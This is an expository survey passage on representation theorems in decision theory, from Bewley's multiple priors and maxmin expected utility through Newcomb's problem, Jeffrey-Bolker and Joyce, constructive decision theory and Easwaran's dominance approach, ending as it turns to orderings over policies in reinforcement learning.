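Bewley named his theory after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. In the simplest version, there are finitely many worlds, the utilities are given, and the agent has strict preferences between utility vectors. Bewley assumes that preference is transitive, respects dominance and satisfies independence, and that the agent never prefers a vector to itself. He also assumes that if the agent prefers y to x, it prefers z to x for every vector z close enough to y.

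Two further assumptions concern events whose probabilities everyone knows, and the agent's preferences after it learns that some event has happened. Bewley proves that for any agent satisfying all the assumptions, there is a closed convex set of priors, each giving every world positive probability, such that the agent prefers x to y exactly when x has higher expected utility under every prior in the set.

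The proof relies mainly on independence. Mixing x and y equally with −y gives (x − y)/2 and the zero vector, so the agent prefers x to y exactly when it prefers x − y to zero. The set K of vectors that the agent prefers to zero therefore determines the whole ordering. Bewley shows that K is an open convex cone, so it contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The separating hyperplane theorem then implies that K is the set of vectors with positive expected utility under every prior in some set.

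In the example, K contains the vectors (x₁, x₂) for which x₁ + 3x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂ are both positive. The difference C − A = (8, −1) gives 5 and 23, so the agent prefers C to A. The difference C − B = (9, −9) gives −18 and 18, so it has no preference between C and B.

Being unable to rank B and C is different from being indifferent between them. If we add 0.1 to both of B's utilities, the agent prefers the improved B to the original but still cannot rank it against C. An indifferent agent would prefer the improved B to C.

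Bewley applies the theory to policies, which he calls "programs" and which specify an action for every state of affairs that might arise, and to mixed policies, which choose among programs at random. He assumes that the agent chooses a program that no other available program beats under every prior in the agent's set. In the example, any mixture of B and C qualifies. With a small change, the proof of the complete class theorem shows that each program chosen this way is Bayes-optimal for some prior in that set.

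Bewley adds an assumption of inertia to determine what an agent does when it has no preference. If an unexpected alternative appears, the agent abandons its current plan only if it prefers the alternative. An agent that plans to follow B stays with B when C appears, and vice versa. Without this assumption, an agent might swap B for C and then C for (0.9, 9.9), which is worse than B in both worlds. With it, every swap raises expected utility under all the priors, so no series of surprises can make the agent worse off in this way. Bewley claims only that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it. He also sees no normative case for completeness when probabilities are unknown, a claim that others dispute.

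Bewley does not say whether the ordering determines the set of priors. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues prove in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2009) that it does in a version based on weak preference, where x is at least as good as y if no prior in the set gives x a lower expected utility. In the example, mixtures of A, B and C are enough to find the set. The agent prefers B to a mixture of C and A if C's share is less than 5/23 (about 0.22), and cannot rank the two if it is larger. At 5/23, B and the mixture have equal expected utility when p = 3/4, so 3/4 is the upper end of the set. Comparing C with mixtures of B and A gives the lower end in the same way.

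This assumes that the agent's utilities are precise. Bewley's theorem for lotteries over consequences derives a single utility function, but requires the agent to rank all lotteries once it knows which world is actual. Nau drops completeness for these comparisons too, and represents the agent's preferences with a convex set of tables like the forager's in the previous section. Each entry in a table combines a world's probability with a consequence's utility.

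Some of these tables may not separate into a probability and a utility. Suppose a forager compares policies using two tables. In one, the mushroom is edible with probability 0.9, and a meal, hunger and poisoning have utilities 10, 0 and −40. In the other, the probability is 0.5 and the utilities are 10, 0 and −10. If one policy scores higher than another in both tables, it also scores higher in their average. But the average has rows (7, 0, −20.5) and (3, 0, −4.5), which no single utility function fits. Adding the average to the set doesn't change the ordering, so preferences alone can't exclude it. Nau shows that the usual state-independence axiom guarantees only that at least one table in the set separates. With a stronger axiom, we can represent the ordering using only tables that separate.

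### The lowest expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent ranks Anscombe and Aumann's acts, which assign a lottery to each world. Its ordering is complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every world is at least as good overall. The agent is also not indifferent between everything. The remaining two axioms replace independence:

- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A constant act gives the same lottery in every world.
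- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

The ordering satisfies these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set of priors such that the agent ranks each act f by

V(f) = min Σ p(w) · u(f(w)),

where the minimum is over the priors p in the set. The set is unique, and u is unique up to its zero and unit.

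For example, B and C tie at 3.25. Mixing each equally with A, which has the same utility in both worlds, gives (1.5, 6) and (6, 1.5), which also tie, at about 2.63. Mixing each equally with C instead breaks the tie, as it did for the worst-case ranking, so full independence fails. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow this because mixing B with C provides a hedge, since B does well where C does badly, while mixing with a constant act such as A does not.

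The proof assigns each act the utility of a constant act that the agent considers equally good. This gives a function I on utility vectors. Certainty-independence implies that adding the same number to every entry of a vector adds that number to I, and that multiplying the vector by a positive number multiplies I by the same number. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(x + y) is at least I(x) + I(y). For each vector x, a separating hyperplane then gives a prior under which the expected utility of x equals I(x) and no other vector's expected utility is below its own value of I. This prior is 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C. Collecting these priors for all vectors gives the set.

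This set stays the same whatever options are available, unlike the prior in a complete class theorem. The worst-case agent discussed earlier, whose apparent prior changed with its options, is the special case in which the set contains every prior.

An agent's choices can be consistent with a single prior even when its preference ordering is not. Suppose the agent with priors from 1/4 to 3/4 chooses from any two of A, B and C, or from all three, along with all mixtures of the available policies. It chooses B over A, C over A, and the even mixture whenever both B and C are available. An expected utility maximiser with p = 1/2 could make all of these choices, but it would be indifferent between B and the even mixture, while the agent ranks the mixture well above B. New options can also reveal the difference. The agent would choose G = (4, 4) over both B and C, and no single prior fits both choices,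 because the first requires p to be at least 2/3 and the second requires p to be at most 1/3.

### One set of priors for both rules

Gilboa and colleagues combine the two theories by giving a decision maker two orderings. The first contains the preferences she can justify to any reasonable person, and it satisfies axioms close to Bewley's. The second contains the preferences that nobody can show are wrong, and it satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Two more axioms link the orderings so that both use the same set of priors.

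This gives a reason for using different independence axioms. A sound argument that B is at least as good as A still applies after we mix both with a third policy. But the agent may have judged B and C equally good only because it knew nothing that favoured either. Gilboa and colleagues see no reason to extend that judgement to mixtures, because one of them may remove the uncertainty.

Ranking by the lowest expected utility never contradicts a preference on which all the priors agree, but it is only one way to rank options on which they disagree. An agent that used p = 0.6 would rank C first at 6.4, then the even mixture at 5.5, B at 4.6 and A at 2, and this ranking is also consistent with every unanimous preference. Gilboa and colleagues mention this alternative and say that their analysis highlights how extreme the minimum rule is.

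The two rules can lead to different behaviour even with the same priors. Suppose an agent holds C = (10, 1) and can trade one unit of utility in world 1 for one in world 2, which gives (9, 2). The trade raises the lowest expected utility from 3.25 to 3.75, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent accepts. Bewley's agent cannot rank the two options, because at p = 3/4 the trade lowers expected utility from 7.75 to 7.25, so it keeps C by inertia. Bewley uses this difference to explain why people may not buy insurance when the probability of a loss is vague, but his theory makes no prediction about Ellsberg's urns, since bets on the two urns are incomparable.

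### Other rules with other priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness clause applies only if we already know that the agent uses the minimum. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, points out that the same ordering typically also fits a rule that averages the lowest and highest expected utilities over a different set of priors. In the example, all three rules in this table give A, B, C and every other policy the same scores:

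| Weight on lowest | Weight on highest | Priors on world 1 | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3/16 to 13/16 | 0.9 × 2.6875 + 0.1 × 8.3125 = 3.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25 |

The last row is Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 1/4 on the best case. The first agent excludes extreme priors and is completely pessimistic about the rest, while the last excludes none and is less pessimistic. Both agents rank all policies identically, so we cannot tell from the ordering whether an agent considers a prior of 0.1 possible.

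Siniscalchi proposes a definition that doesn't depend on choosing a rule. A prior is plausible if there is a convex set of acts, including all the constant ones, on which the agent's preferences fit expected utility with that prior and no other. In the example, a policy's score is its expected utility under p = 1/4 if it does at least as well in world 1 as in world 2, and under p = 3/4 if it does at least as well in world 2 as in world 1. These are the only plausible priors, whichever row of the table is used. The prior 1/2 belongs to all three sets but isn't plausible, because it matches the scores only of policies with equal utility in both worlds, and every other prior matches those scores too.

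We could find the plausible priors by offering small bets. For example, if an agent will follow C with probability 0.9 and otherwise receive a bet that pays one unit of utility in world 1, it values the bet as highly as a sure 0.25 units. If B replaces C, the agent values the bet at 0.75 units, because the bet now pays in the world where B does badly. Siniscalchi describes a general procedure of this kind but calls it a thought experiment, because it is hard to know in practice which acts to start from.

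He keeps Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except for uncertainty aversion, which he replaces with an axiom called No Local Hedging. Roughly, under this axiom, mixing two acts with nearly the same results in every world provides no hedge. Two acts are mixture-neutral if the value of any mixture of them is the weighted average of their values. In the example, A and C are mixture-neutral, but B and C are not. The precise axiom requires that any sequence of acts that approaches a limit contain a subsequence in which every pair is mixture-neutral and remains so under small changes to the acts.

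An ordering satisfies these axioms exactly when we can divide the utility vectors into finitely many regions, each with its own prior, so that the agent ranks every vector by its expected utility under its region's prior. Where regions meet, their priors must give the same expected utility. The regions and priors are unique, and the priors are exactly the plausible priors.

An agent that uses the minimum satisfies the axioms if and only if its set of priors has finitely many extreme points, or corners, and these are its plausible priors. With two worlds, the set is a range of probabilities with at most two extreme points, so this condition always holds. With three worlds, the set could be a disc, which has infinitely many extreme points, so the theorem would not apply.

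Siniscalchi's result identifies the probabilities that the agent uses to evaluate policies, but it doesn't fully answer the original question of which probabilities the agent thinks possible. The agent in the table's last row would say that p could be 0, yet 0 isn't a plausible prior. The plausible priors also don't determine the ordering on their own. An agent that maximises its highest expected utility over the range from 1/4 to 3/4 has the same two plausible priors, but it evaluates each policy with the prior more favourable to that policy, so it scores B and C at 7.75 and their even mixture at 5.5.

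### Concave evaluations and convex sets

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel use sets of priors in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. In the simplest case, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent maximises its lowest expected utility over that set. The theory relies on a duality that matches concave functions with convex sets. A function is concave if its value at a mixture is never less than the weighted average of its values at the parts.

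Consider the policies that pick B with probability r and C otherwise. The agent with priors from 1/4 to 3/4 gives them the score

min(3.25 + 4.5r, 7.75 − 4.5r).

This score peaks at 5.5 when r = 1/2 and falls in a straight line on either side. One line corresponds to utilities of 3.25 for C and 7.75 for B, and the other to the same numbers swapped. The agent therefore evaluates mixed policies as if an adversary chose between these two utility assignments after seeing r, which is why the agent gains from randomising.

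A complete class theorem gives only one line. For the even mixture, this line comes from the prior 1/2, under which every mixture of B and C scores 5.5. The line is horizontal and touches the tent at its peak, which shows that r = 1/2 is optimal, but it lies above the score of every other mixture. The minimum of the two sloping lines gives the correct score for every mixture. In general, a continuous concave function equals the minimum of all the straight lines above it, or hyperplanes in higher dimensions.

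Kosoy and Appel apply the same fact to functions of utilities. With finitely many worlds, each hyperplane consists of a weight m(w) for each world and a constant b, and the agent's evaluation of a utility vector x is

V(x) = min (Σ m(w) · x(w) + b),

where the minimum is over a closed convex set of pairs (m, b). The set is unique if it also contains every hyperplane that lies above another one in it. If the weights always sum to 1 and b is zero, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula.

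The constants allow for more kinds of agent. Suppose we add the weights (0.3, 0.3) and the constant 2 to the priors from 1/4 to 3/4. One interpretation is that the environment exists with probability 0.6, and otherwise the agent receives a utility of 5 whatever it does. The agent then scores (20, 10) at 11 and (15, 14) at 10.7. If we mix each equally with (0, 0), the scores become 6.25 and 6.35, so the preference reverses. This violates certainty-independence, but the duality still recovers the agent's whole evaluation. Infra-Bayesian agents need such constants because learning from an observation can turn a set of ordinary probability distributions into one with constants. The constants let the agent keep track of the utility it expected if the observation had been different, so it still follows its original plan.

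A representation theorem has to start from the agent's ordering, but the duality applies to its scores. Cubing every score in the tent leaves the ranking of the mixtures unchanged but makes the function non-concave. We therefore need something like Gilboa and Schmeidler's comparison with constant acts to get from the ordering to the scores.

Kosoy has asked whether another decision rule could replace the minimum in infra-Bayesianism. Her test is learnability, which concerns an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis in a class holds. The class is learnable if, as the agent cares more and more about the distant future, a single policy can come arbitrarily close to the best score achievable under each hypothesis. With the minimum rule, the agent can learn some natural classes, such as a class of finite environments in which it can always get from any situation to any other.

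A fixed-weight average of the lowest and highest expected utilities also passes the test. Any rule whose score never falls when the set of distributions grows seems to pass too, but Kosoy considers these rules uninteresting because they amount to assuming that nature cooperates with the agent. Adding the lowest expected values of two different reward functions fails in general. Kosoy leaves open whether any other continuous rule passes, and suggests that if none does, this would be a new justification for the minimum. But the fixed-weight averages would still pass, so the result would support a family of rules rather than the minimum alone.

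### AIXI and missing probability

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at sets of priors in a different way. They generalise AIXI, the idealised agent from earlier, to maximise a utility function over whole histories instead of a sum of rewards. They require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future have little effect on utility. Otherwise there may be no best policy, because the agent might always gain by waiting one more step, just as naming a larger number was always better in the earlier example.

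A different problem comes from AIXI's hypotheses, which are computer programs that predict what the agent will observe. Some of these programs stop making predictions after finitely many steps, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities such a program gives to the possible next observations therefore sum to less than 1. A utility function over infinite histories doesn't determine how to treat the missing probability.

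One common interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and the history ends. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. Each hypothesis then corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that divide the missing probability among the possible continuations. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value that here equals the lowest expected utility over the set.

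Interpreting missing probability as death or as ignorance can reverse the ranking of policies. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, half of the remaining probability goes missing before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the missing probability is valued by the worst possible continuation. When 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, that continuation still gives 1 at every step, which adds another 2/3. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3 and is the better policy. If a reward of 0 is also possible, and no reward is negative, the two interpretations agree, and both give AIXI's standard value.

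The ignorance interpretation also has a computational advantage. If the utility function is never negative and a program can approximate it from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This isn't always possible under the death interpretation.

The problem Siniscalchi found also arises here. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, when utilities are nonnegative, the lowest expected utility over the set equals the expected utility under a single probability distribution that includes histories that end, each assigned the utility of its worst infinite continuation. An agent that assigns a definite probability to dying, and values death in this way, therefore ranks policies exactly as an ignorant, pessimistic agent does. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that redistributing the missing probability in a principled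 way might be better.

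## Alternatives to Savage's acts: propositions, programs and dominance

The theorems so far, whether they use one prior or a set, score a policy in each world and weight the worlds by probabilities that don't depend on the policy. This makes sense if the policy has no bearing on which world is actual. But if something in the environment predicts the agent's policy and responds to the prediction, it is no longer obvious what should count as a world, and the choice can change how policies are ranked.

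### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take one box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal dollars. We can divide the possibilities into worlds in two ways:

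| Choice | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

If the worlds are "full" and "empty", taking both boxes dominates and scores $1,000 more under every prior. If the worlds are "right" and "wrong", neither choice dominates. When the probability of a right prediction is 0.9, taking one box scores 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both scores 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $101,000. With these worlds, taking one box is Bayes-optimal as long as the probability of a right prediction is at least 0.5005.

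Savage needs states that are independent of the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, we could divide the possibilities by whether the box is full. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the box, but it is evidence about it, since the box is full with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. We could instead divide the possibilities by whether the prediction is right. That has probability 0.9 whatever the agent chooses, but the choice affects whether the prediction is right. If the box is already full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. Easwaran points out that no division of the possibilities is independent of the agent's choice in both senses.

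Easwaran discusses a proposal by Frederic Schick to give each choice its own set of worlds. "The box is full" would then describe one world for an agent that takes one box and a different world for an agent that takes both. We can apply dominance only after deciding which worlds in one set correspond to which in the other. Matching them by the contents of the box favours taking both, while matching them by whether the prediction is right leaves the choices unranked. Easwaran doesn't say which matching is correct.

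The same difficulty affects utility vectors, because comparing u(π, w) with u(π′, w) assumes that we can change the policy while keeping the world fixed.

### Ranking propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem in 1966, does without a separate category of acts. The agent ranks propositions, such as "the box is full" or "I take both boxes". Roughly, it prefers X to Y if it would rather learn that X is true. A policy enters the ranking as the proposition that the agent follows it. The value of an act A is

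V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A and S),

where the sum runs over the worlds S and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. In Newcomb's problem, this gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, whichever of the two divisions we use. The approach is known as evidential decision theory, because it treats the agent's choice as evidence about the world.

Bolker's theorem needs neither mixed policies nor imaginary acts such as getting a good meal from a poisonous mushroom. Its central axiom, averaging, requires "X or Y" to rank between X and Y when the two can't both be true. The theorem does require infinitely many propositions, because the agent must be able to divide any proposition it considers possible into less probable ones.

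The uniqueness clause is weaker than Savage's. Suppose we set the value of a proposition that is certainly true to zero. For a suitable number c, we can then replace P and V by

P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X)),

provided 1 + cV(X) is always positive. The product of probability and value stays the same, so V′ still averages correctly. It also rises whenever V does, so the ordering is unchanged. For example, suppose the forager's day will end in a meal, hunger or illness, and let c = 1/2:

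| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Meal or hunger | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Hunger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Meal or illness | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hunger or illness | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| Illness | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both pairs of columns give the same ranking, but the forager thinks a meal and illness equally likely in the first pair and a meal three times as likely as illness in the second. The ordering therefore doesn't always show which of two propositions the agent considers more probable. It does fix the ratio of their probabilities if the agent finds them equally good, because both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. If values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only c = 0 keeps every factor positive, so the probabilities are unique.

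Another gap concerns policies the agent has rejected. If it is certain to take one box, then "I take both boxes" has probability zero, and its value is undefined. Jeffrey gave all such propositions the same value by convention, and distinguished the agent's values before and after it makes up its mind. The philosopher James Joyce replies in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (2009, the online edition of a chapter from his 1999 book) that someone who is sure to do A may still want to say that B would have been better than C. He therefore takes conditional probabilities as basic, so that P(S | B) can be defined even when B has probability zero.

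### Joyce's theorem for causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists object that taking one box is evidence that it is full but can't change its contents, which are already settled. They evaluate an act by what it would cause, so they replace P(S | A) with the probability of S on the supposition that the agent were to do A. In Newcomb's problem, the box is equally likely to be full under either supposition, so the expected payoff of taking both boxes is always $1,000 higher.

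Two earlier representation theorems for this view built on existing theorems. Allan Gibbard added two conditions to Savage's axioms. The agent must be certain what each act would lead to in each world, in every respect it cares about, and certain that its acts don't affect which world is actual. His theorem still uses Savage's imaginary acts. Brad Armendt used a theory by Peter Fishburn, which requires that for any two events there be an act the agent would rather perform given the first than given the second. Joyce concludes that no such act exists when the first event is an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace and happiness.

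Joyce's own theorem uses two rankings of propositions under suppositions. One ranks them by likelihood, for example whether a box is more likely to be full supposing that the agent takes one box than supposing that it takes both. The other ranks them by preference. If the rankings satisfy his axioms, they can be represented by probabilities and values for every proposition under every supposition. The probabilities are unique, and the values are unique once a zero and a unit are chosen.

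The proof first applies a version of Bolker's theorem to each supposition separately. This gives each supposition its own scale of value, with an arbitrary zero and unit. Comparisons across suppositions then put the scales on a common zero and unit. Suppose two propositions have values 10 and 0 on the first scale, and the agent finds them as good, respectively, as two propositions with values 3 and 1 on the second. Multiplying the second scale by 5 and subtracting 5 turns 3 and 1 into 10 and 0. One axiom ensures that any two scales either overlap or are linked by a chain of overlapping scales.

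Causal and evidential decision theorists can both use this theorem. The evidential theorist adds an axiom that makes supposing A the same as learning A, and the causal theorist adds one that ties supposition to what A would cause. The theorem therefore does not determine how many boxes the agent should take in Newcomb's problem. Joyce thinks the two sides agree about what makes an outcome valuable but disagree about which beliefs the agent should use to evaluate its acts.

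The probabilities are unique because the agent's comparisons of likelihood are part of the data. An ordering over policies alone would not make them unique. Joyce doesn't consider this a defect, because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the rules of rational belief to rules of rational desire.

### Ranking programs

In Savage's theory and its relatives, the analyst usually decides what the worlds and consequences are. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start from the agent's preferences over programs and derive the worlds and consequences from them. A program has the form "if t, then a, else b", where t is a test (a statement that is true or false) and a and b are simple actions or further programs. With the test "the cap is brown" and the actions of eating and leaving, the possible programs amount to the forager's four policies.

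The main axiom is cancellation. It applies to two lists of programs of the same length if, for every combination of test results, each action occurs equally often in both lists. If the agent weakly prefers every program in the first list except the last to its counterpart in the second, it must weakly prefer the last program in the second list to the last in the first. For example, let the first list be "eat only brown caps" and "eat only white caps", and the second "never eat" and "always eat". Whatever the cap's colour, a forager would eat it under one program in each list and leave it under the other. A forager that prefers eating only brown caps to never eating must therefore weakly prefer always eating to eating only white caps.

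Cancellation implies transitivity and a form of Savage's sure-thing principle, but it is stronger than both together. Suppose a forager would rather have a meal if the cap is brown and a snack if it is white than the reverse. It would also rather have a snack if the cap is brown and nothing if it is white than the reverse. But it would rather have a meal if the cap is white and nothing if it is brown than the reverse. Blume and colleagues show that a complete ordering can include these three preferences and still satisfy transitivity and the sure-thing condition. Cancellation excludes this ordering because it requires an agent with the first two preferences to have the opposite of the third.

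For a complete ordering of finitely many programs, cancellation holds exactly when there are worlds, consequences, a prior and a utility function that reproduce the ordering as expected utility. The worlds can be the combinations of test results. Suppose the forager's ranking, from best to worst, is only brown, never, always, only white. If there are two worlds, brown and white, each with probability 1/2, and eating a brown-capped mushroom has utility 6, eating a white-capped one −16 and leaving either 0, the programs score 3, 0, −5 and −8. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with utilities 1, −20 and 0 give the same ranking. Neither version includes the fact that some mushrooms are poisonous.

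This theorem has no uniqueness clause. If the agent can also rank randomised programs and its ordering is complete and continuous, the programs' scores become unique up to the choice of zero and unit, but the prior is still not unique. The theorem also covers incomplete orderings, where the agent prefers one program to another if the first scores higher under all the priors and utility functions in a set, much as in Bewley's theory.

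Sometimes the derived worlds contain distinctions that the agent cannot express. Suppose the consequences must be $50,000 or $0, and the agent ranks buying 100 shares of Alphabet strictly between them. With only one world, the purchase would have to lead to one of the two amounts, and the agent would be indifferent between the purchase and that amount. The theorem therefore needs at least two worlds, one where the shares are a good investment and one where they are bad, even if the agent has no test that distinguishes them.

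Starting from programs also allows for agents that react to wording. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18% of people when the statistics were given as numbers of survivors, and by 44% when the same statistics were given as numbers of deaths. An agent that doesn't notice that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are equivalent can treat them as different tests, and its preferences can still satisfy cancellation.

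This flexibility means the theorem doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either. If we know only that an agent prefers taking one box to taking both, we can represent the agent as maximising expected dollars with the worlds "right" and "wrong". We can represent an agent with the opposite preference the same way by using the worlds "full" and "empty".

### Building up from dominance

Easwaran works in the opposite direction, assuming that the agent already has probabilities and utilities and asking which preferences it ought to have. Like Wald, he starts with dominance, but Wald only identified a class of policies worth considering. Easwaran also wants to rank the policies outside that class, because some irrational choices are worse than others.

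His version of dominance requires one act to be better than another in every world. The usual version, which allows ties in some worlds, can conflict with symmetry when there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose a spinner can stop anywhere on a circle. Bet X pays if it stops at a marked point or any whole number of radians past it. Bet Y is the same, except that it doesn't pay at the marked point. X does at least as well everywhere and better at one point, so the usual version ranks X above Y. But turning the circle by one radian converts X into Y, so an agent that thinks every position equally likely should be indifferent between them.

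He supplements dominance with two kinds of indifference. The first is that exchanging the outcomes of equally probable worlds makes no difference. For example, if p = 2/3, splitting world 1 into equally probable halves turns the policies A = (2, 2), B = (1, 10) and C = (10, 1) into (2, 2, 2), (1, 1, 10) and (10, 10, 1). C is then as good as (1, 10, 10), which is at least as good as B in every world, so C is at least as good as B. A is still unranked against the other two.

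The second rule lets a gain in one world make up for an equal loss in an equally probable world. Moving 3 units from the third world to the first turns B into (1 + 3, 1, 10 − 3) = (4, 1, 7), and moving another 3 to the second gives (4, 4, 4). In the same way, C becomes (7, 7, 7). Now C is better than B, and B is better than A, in every world. Easwaran proves that with numerical probabilities and utilities, this method yields every preference that expected utility requires between acts with finite expected values.

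Easwaran's dominance-based theory also ranks some acts that expected utility cannot compare. For example, suppose a game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, and adding 1 to every payoff leaves it infinite, but dominance ranks the game with the larger payoffs higher. Some other acts remain unranked, and Easwaran leaves open whether they are truly incomparable. He checks at each stage that the new indifferences don't contradict any earlier preference, so additions to the theory can fill gaps without reversing its rankings.

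Since the method starts with the prior, we can't use it to find an agent's prior. It also doesn't justify expected utility from dominance alone. An agent that maximises its worst case can accept dominance and the first rule, but it ranks (4, 4, 4) above (1, 1, 10) and so rejects the second. The trade-off rule largely replaces the independence axiom of earlier theorems, and it assumes that we can compare units of utility across worlds. Easwaran presents the rules as replaceable and suggests that a different trade-off rule might suit agents that dislike risk.

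### Representations that exclude nothing

A representation theorem can be so general that we learn nothing about an agent from it. Chu and Halpern (2003) prove in *Great Expectations. Part I* that every preference relation over acts, even a cyclic or incomplete one, has what they call a generalised expected utility representation. They replace probabilities and numerical utilities with almost any scales of plausibility and value, and they allow almost any operations for combining them instead of multiplication and addition.

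The proof builds the agent's preferences into the formula. Each consequence is its own utility, and each set of worlds is its own plausibility. "Multiplying" a set of worlds by a consequence pairs every world in the set with that consequence, and "adding" combines the pairs into one list. The generalised expected utility of B = (1, 10) is therefore the list "1 in world 1, 10 in world 2", which is B itself. We then define one list as greater than another whenever the agent prefers the first list's act to the second's. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C satisfies the formula, because this "greater than" relation can also be cyclic.

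The only preferences the formula can't represent are those between acts whose consequences match in every world. If the consequences are just "wet" and "dry", for example, it can't represent a preference for a red umbrella over a blue one. Adding the colour to the consequences would fix this.

Chu and Halpern value this generality because they want a common framework for comparing decision rules. They show how to add restrictions one at a time, and match each of Savage's first six axioms with a condition on the formula. Transitivity, for instance, requires "greater than" to be transitive among the acts' scores. The sure-thing principle requires that when two sums share a term, replacing it with the same new term in both doesn't change which sum is greater.

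Some restrictions look substantial but exclude no preference relation. For example, Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation has a representation in which adding the same term to two values never reverses their order. This is possible because the sums need not be the scores of any acts.

Representing a decision rule is harder than representing a single ordering. A rule produces an ordering from any beliefs and tastes, and a representation has to reproduce all these orderings without altering the beliefs and tastes. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, show that many rules have such a representation, but that ranking acts by the Choquet integral, which Wyeth and Hutter use, can be represented only if we may change how the beliefs and tastes are expressed while preserving their order.

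Ordinary expected utility can also become empty if we choose the worlds and consequences after seeing the preferences. Take the worst-case agent, which ranks the even mixture of B and C first, then A, then B and C tied. We can invent a single world in which each of these four options has its own consequence, with utilities 5.5, 2, 1 and 1 in that order. The agent now maximises expected utility, and its violation of independence has disappeared because we no longer treat the mixture as a mixture. Blume and colleagues cite a more general 2016 result by Konrad Grabiszewski. If preferences over a finite set of Savage's acts are complete and transitive and respect a form of dominance, some other choice of worlds and consequences makes them fit expected utility. The result that any deterministic behaviour is optimal for something, covered in a later section, raises a similar worry.

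For a representation to be informative, then, its axioms must exclude some orderings under a description of the options that we fixed in advance. The forager's four policies show how much different requirements exclude. Without ties, there are six pairs to compare and 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers:

| Requirement | Sets of answers that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Generalised expected utility | 64 |
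| Transitivity | 24 |
| Cancellation, with cap colour as the only test | 8 |
| Expected utility with the worlds "edible" and "poisonous" and the original utilities | 4 |

In the last row, every possible ranking puts eating only brown caps above eating only white ones. A forager with the opposite preference could still satisfy cancellation, which leaves the utilities of eating brown and white caps free to vary. But the forager fails the last requirement, because we have already specified what the mushrooms do and how often each kind has a brown cap.

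## Orderings over policies in reinforcement learning, from 2011

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, researchers usually fix in advance how the options are described. Their standard model is the Markov decision process. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R assigns a number to each step. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1/2, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

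Much of this work considers policies that choose an action, or a probability for each action, from the current state alone. The value of such a policy is its expected discounted reward, which we can write as

V(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over states s and actions a. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If the reward depends on the next state, R(s, a) is its average.

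This formula looks like expected utility under a prior, Σ p(w) u(π, w). The visit counts, which depend on the environment, take the place of the utility vector, and the rewards take the place of the prior, although rewards can be negative and needn't sum to 1. We can therefore ask which orderings over policies some reward function reproduces, and how much each ordering constrains the rewards.

### Probabilities from preferences over rewards

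Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as known and derive the agent's probabilities. Their agent considers contracts, each of which lists a reward, possibly negative, for every event that might happen. They assume that:

- the agent is willing to accept or to reject every contract, and may be willing to do either;
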